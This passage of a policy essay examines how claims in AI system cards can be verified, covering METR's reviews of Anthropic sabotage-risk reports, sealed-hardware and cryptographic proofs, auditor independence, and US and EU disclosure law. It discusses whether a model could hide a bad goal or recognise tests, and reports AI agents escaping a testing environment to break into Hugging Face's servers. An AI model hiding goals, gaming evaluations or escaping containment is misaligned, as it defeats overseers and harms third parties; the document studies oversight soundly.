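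A large developer can easily afford an AAL-1 audit, but time is a bigger problem. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so at Anthropic's recent pace of releases, auditors could finish their report on a model after its successor was on sale. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have them examine the whole company, monitor for changes, and withdraw a finding automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. This seems right for things that change slowly, such as how a company approves a release, but every published score still needs its own check.

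The proposal's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI companies and could gain work if it were adopted. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing it recommends. But the authors also want a separate body, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, to inspect the auditors and bar bad ones.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

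Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal and an external review, which show how such an examination works in practice. In it, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4 or 4.1 taking harmful actions on its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's external review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), took about ten weeks.

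METR read the full report, the draft internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR had used a similar list for GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results.

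One of METR's follow-up questions exposed a mistake that no reader of the published report could have discovered. Anthropic had first answered that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR couldn't directly check some other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to compare the company's answers with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them, but managed to interview only one. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

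METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether Opus 4 could hide a bad goal. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that concealing a bad goal might not be a complex task, because training could make it instinctive and leave no sign of it in the written reasoning. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's ability to recognise tests had not distorted the alignment results. It wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or training data.

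METR's earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had addressed the others. None of the issues changed METR's agreement with the conclusion. METR agreed in its summary that the risk was "low" and in the body that it was "very low", though the second statement covers only use inside Anthropic. The wording still resembles the error in the Fable 5 card's summary.

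Anthropic's redactions were fairly small and covered matters such as how it filtered training data and how its models differed. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions, found the redactions reasonable, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one. The redacted items that mattered to METR's conclusions were the estimate of the increase in computing and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information.

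METR reviewed an argument, and its account of the process describes no attempt to trace individual scores to their logs or to repeat Anthropic's tests. The review therefore gives little assurance about the numbers in the system card, but it is good evidence that a well-informed outsider can find gaps that readers can't, at least when the company cooperates.

### More access and less to read

Later reviews followed the same pattern. When METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, it read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR reviewed both the February and March versions (METR, 2026).

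In another review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that part, but METR noted that the argument relied substantially on private evidence, including an internal survey and internal tests. Anthropic had summarised this evidence rather than redacting it. A report with no redactions can therefore be harder to check than one with several, because nothing marks what is missing.

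Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still redact some sensitive findings.

Anthropic used that power heavily in METR's assessment, published three weeks later, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasoned that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and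 whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The evaluators had more access than in the 2025 review, but the public saw less of the evidence. This may be unavoidable when evaluating research speed, since the best evidence is probably a description of the research itself. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

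*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, sums up the difficulty in its title. An evaluator can have months of access and come away with impressions that nobody else can test. Usable evidence requires a precise question, a method that another team could repeat, and permission to publish the result. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, similarly said of Anthropic's arrangement that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

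An auditor could choose ten scores from a system card, check whether they match the logs, and publish the answer without revealing anything about how the company trained the model.

### Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

Two technical methods could reduce the need to trust the auditor or the developer. One is to run the test on a processor designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner.

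The developer would load the encrypted model, and the test's owner would load the encrypted questions. Both parties would inspect the testing software beforehand. The processor would run the test and release only the score and a signed statement containing hashes of the model, the questions and the software. Anyone could check the signature against the chip maker's public key.

This would suit private tests, because neither side would see the other's secrets. It would also have removed ARC Prize's objection to testing Fable 5, since Anthropic could not have kept a record of the tasks.

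The signature shows that those files, run together, produced that score, provided that the chip maker has kept its signing keys safe and nobody has tampered with the processor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors destroy some chips to examine them for signs of tampering.

They include hardware verification only at AAL-4. Their estimate of several million dollars a year covers continuous checks on an entire company, so it is a poor guide to the price of one sealed test, which would be a much smaller job.

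The other method is a cryptographic proof. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without revealing them. For each question, the developer then produces a proof that the committed weights lead to the stated answer. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker, as long as the method and its software are sound.

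Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, because the proof has to account for every step of the calculation. If a test of 1,000 questions costs $2,000 to run and proofs cost 1,000 times as much, proving every answer would cost $2 million. The developer could instead commit to all its answers first and then prove 60 that the auditor picks at random, which would cost $120,000. If the developer had raised its score by five points with 50 false answers, there would be only about a 4% chance that the auditor picked none of them.

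Proofs are less suited to tests in which a model works for hours with other software. The proof would cover the model's calculations, but someone would still have to verify what the other programs did. Sealed hardware works better for these tests if all the software fits inside the protected machine.

Neither method reveals whether the test was good. The signature would be valid even if leaked questions had inflated the score or the test was the uncorrected version of FrontierMath. A developer could also run a sealed test ten times and publish the best result, unless the hardware numbered every run and the developer had to account for each one. A signed score applies only to the model that was tested. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would also need to verify the machines that serve them.

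### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An auditor that depends on a company for money has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for the most lenient terms. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would pay the auditor. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic picks the evaluators, which include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

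An investigation is not independent if the company sets its limits, even if the investigators take no payment. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Redwood Research took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI limited its investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the break-in.

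In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week of the operation. Although some limits are reasonable in an urgent investigation, an auditor who sees only one week of data can't say much about the other weeks, and readers need to know who chose that week.

The right to publish has varied from one assessment to the next:

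| Assessment | What the company could control |
|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, and changed nothing |
| METR's report on several companies, early 2026 | The companies had no right to approve it |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any private information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI set the access, but Apollo may explain its conditions and limits |

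METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement, but warns that the pilot project behind it was not designed to provide robust accountability. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six evaluators will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. The evaluators have the right to explain what they could not see, which is valuable because readers could otherwise take a narrow investigation as evidence that the models are safe.

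Apollo was one of four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord, in which companies had agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The agreements may fulfill that pledge and still fall short of Altman's promise, which was stronger.

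### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn much of what they know from employees, who need to be sure what they are allowed to say. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging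 Face incident. OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations.

The researchers gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI had told him in conversation, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

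In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that OpenAI had given Wang the email access for recruiting and had not removed it when asked, and that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and believed that senior staff supported the work.

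The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and may be unable to describe a breach without revealing more of them. The researchers' accounts are specific, but they come from people defending their own conduct. According to their letter, the company was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", so Korbak may have followed the rules as he understood them while OpenAI sincerely believed he had broken them.

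Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to auditors. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but that did not happen, since METR was among the four groups that signed in November. The researchers also asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups, which seems worth doing whoever is right about the dismissals. With written rules agreed before an audit starts, employees would know what they could share, and the company would have firmer grounds for acting against anyone who shared more.

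## What does the law require of reported numbers, and who answers for a false one?

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic agreed. But the law now requires some reporting from developers of the most advanced models. These duties took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and New York's begin on January 1, 2027. None of these laws requires every number in a system card to be correct. They mostly concern very serious risks, and only public authorities can enforce them.

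### Which documents must exist

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a "transparency report" with each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that includes this information meets the reporting requirement.

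SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping human control.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's wording on published documents and false statements. It also lets a new state office add reporting requirements, so New York could in principle start to demand trial counts or item-level results. On November 17, the attorney general announced a unit to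 enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a public system card. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists what providers of general-purpose models must do, and the only item on the list that they must publish is a summary of their training content. Test results belong in technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand. Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 also give the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, of which the public gets at most a summary. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

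| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report | The same | Summary of training content |
| Documents for officials | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documentation; answers to formal requests |
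| Rule on accuracy | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | The same | No incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests |
| Excuse for mistakes | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | The same | The mistake was neither intentional nor negligent |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
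| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws may not last in their current form. A federal law could override SB 53, and the Trump administration has pushed for a single federal law. xAI is challenging a different California law, which requires disclosures about training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continues, partly because consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality.

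### Material, misleading and reasonable

A wrong number breaks California's ban only if it makes a statement about catastrophic risk, or the developer's handling of it, materially false or misleading. SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In other areas of American law, a false statement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision, and a court would probably apply a similar test here. If Mythos Preview had really produced 171 working exploits in the Firefox test instead of 181, nobody would have judged its hacking ability differently. An error that moved a model across a danger threshold would be a much stronger case.

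The ban exempts statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that honestly believed a score but never checked it could still lose the protection. In this respect California's rule resembles the EU's, since the Commission can also fine a developer for carelessness. A California Assembly analysis lists the exception among the changes that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

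The good-faith exception applies only to false statements. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report or to follow its own framework, and good faith is not a defence to those violations, although the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue could break the ban on false statements without being fined.

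According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's law barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in any document the law required. That version would have covered more subjects and dealt directly with missing results, but a prosecutor would have had to prove that the developer acted knowingly. The final version drops both the word "omissions" and the need to prove knowledge.

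### Four errors under the same laws

| Error | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Only if it is material to catastrophic risk and the developer can't show that the statement was reasonable | Only if it is in an answer to a formal request, and at least careless |
| Mislabelled chart | Rarely, because the surrounding text usually gives the right meaning | The same as for a wrong number |
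| Changed test setting | Only if it makes a comparison misleading; neither law requires developers to publish settings | If the AI Office asked for the setting and got an incomplete answer |
| Omitted result | If the report fails to summarise the results of a required risk assessment | If the request covered it |

Most of the errors people have found in system cards would not break these laws. A mistyped SWE-bench score has no obvious connection to catastrophic risk. The reversed "Dishonesty rate" label in the Mythos Preview card contradicted the rest of the document, so a careful reader would soon have noticed the error.

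The closest known case is probably the Mythos Preview risk report, in which Anthropic overstated how much of its monitoring system testers had attacked. The statement concerned the management of a serious risk, but Anthropic soon corrected it without changing its overall conclusion. A prosecutor might therefore have struggled to show that the original statement was either material or unreasonable.

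Changes in test settings are harder to deal with, because two correct numbers can make a misleading comparison. Suppose a developer reports that a new model scored lower than its predecessor on a bioweapons test, but doesn't mention that it gave the new model half as much time. This could be a misleading statement under SB 53 if the developer used the comparison to argue that the risk had fallen, but the case would be weaker if it only printed both scores in a table.

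Omissions are a little easier to challenge, since SB 53 requires developers to report the results of risk assessments, though only as "summaries". A developer that ran ten tests and described nine could argue that its summary was adequate, unless the tenth would have changed the conclusion.

Neither state explicitly requires a developer to correct a transparency report that turns out to be wrong. New York will be able to charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its registration, such as its owners or contact details. New York has no similar daily charge for a wrong test result.

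### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known complaint under SB 53 concerned a sentence in a system card rather than a number. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026, and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

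OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous about this and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the framework was ambiguous at all. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work.

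The complaint raises two legal questions. The first is whether OpenAI followed its framework, which depends on what the framework meant on the day of the release. Good faith wouldn't excuse a violation of the framework, but the framework's ambiguity would make one harder to prove. The second is whether OpenAI made a false statement about the model's autonomy or its own compliance. The good-faith exception could protect OpenAI even if the statement was false, as long as its reliance on indirect tests was reasonable. To judge that, the attorney general would need the test results and some evidence of how well the tests predict autonomy.

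The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public. OpenAI may have been right about its framework. But a developer shouldn't have to explain in a system card what its framework meant, because SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to the framework with a justification. Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold raises a similar question about when a clarification is really a change.

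### Who would notice a false number

The Midas Project could make its complaint because both documents were public, but nobody could have spotted a false test result that way. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws, instead describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. ARI's description seems closer to the text. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections or require developers to keep the logs behind a score, though it does require them to keep for five years anything they redact from a published document.

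Employees are the most likely to know that a number is false. SB 53 protects those who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about a false score would have to look elsewhere for protection. The final text of New York's law has no section on whistleblowers.

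The EU has stronger legal powers. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order changes, and it has opened channels for public complaints and whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). A developer that receives such a request risks a fine for a careless answer. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

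### Customers and investors

Consumer-protection law covers claims about ordinary capabilities as well as catastrophic risks. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. They have already acted over reported AI test results, though against small companies. The commission alleged that Workado's detector of AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate, was only 53% accurate on general text, and in 2025 it ordered the company to stop making the claim without evidence. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of hospital records and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

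Both cases concerned one advertised number for one product. A benchmark table in a launch post is similar, because customers use it to choose a model, but a figure deep in a 300-page system card is less like an advertisement. State attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have violated consumer-protection law, but the letter was about the July break-in, not a reported score.

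Investors can also sue over false statements. To win a fraud case in the United States, they generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they lost money as a result. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, cite a count of 16 AI-related class actions by investors in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023. Those percentages imply 15 cases in 2024 and seven in 2023, so most of the growth came in 2024. The count covers all kinds of AI-related claims.

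Pao and colleagues, corporate lawyers, draw on a case against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. Cruise had called its cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4" autonomy. In March 2025 a court rejected the investors' claim about the first phrase but let their claim about the second go ahead, because Level 4 has a technical definition that a court can test the statement against. By the same logic, an AI company that called its model "our safest yet" would probably face little risk, while one that wrongly reported a score of 80% or wrongly placed a model below a defined threshold could face a lawsuit. The court also compared Cruise's public account of an accident with what regulators had learned. SB 53 will give investors more documents to compare in this way.

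A stock-market listing would increase this risk considerably. Anthropic was aiming for one in 2026, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code*. Investors who buy shares in a listing can sue over a materially false statement in the offering document without proving that the company knew it was false. A system card is not normally part of that document, but a company that repeated a score from the card there would face this stricter rule if the score was materially false. After the listing, a correction that lowered the share price could also prompt a class action on behalf of thousands of shareholders.

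### More accurate or just shorter?

The case for liability is that a developer will check its numbers more carefully if mistakes are expensive. But *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

Pao and colleagues' advice supports both arguments. They tell companies to document the factual basis of every AI claim before making it, which should catch many mistyped and mislabelled figures. They also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because a court is less likely to measure such language against a formal definition. A company that followed both recommendations would publish fewer false numbers, but some of that reduction would come from publishing fewer numbers overall.

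So far, there is little sign that SB 53 has made system cards shorter. Anthropic's 317-page card and xAI's first extensive documentation both came out after the law took effect. Anthropic withheld most of its staff speed-up figures, but it gave competition as the reason. This evidence is weak because nobody knows what the companies would have published without SB 53, and no court has yet established how strict the law is.

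California's penalties may be too small to have much effect either way. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their most basic outside audit at $300,000 or more. For a developer concerned only with avoiding a single $1 million fine, that audit would be worth buying only if it lowered the chance of the fine by at least 30 percentage points. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, so a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. Bad publicity and investors' lawsuits could cost far more than California's fine.

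Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) doubts that disclosure will be enough without proper enforcement and performance standards, citing financial disclosure before the 2008 crash and nutrition labels during the obesity epidemic. These examples concern whether disclosure changes behaviour, not whether the disclosures are accurate. Evidence from clinical trials is more relevant, but it suggests only that a legal duty gets more results published, even with little enforcement, and not that the results are right.

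The effect of liability probably depends on how much a developer has to publish. Under SB 53, a developer could replace a 300-page card with a few pages of summaries and still comply, and the shorter card would contain fewer statements that someone could challenge. If the law also required trial counts, settings and item-level results, the developer couldn't reduce its risk by leaving them out, so checking them would be the safer choice.
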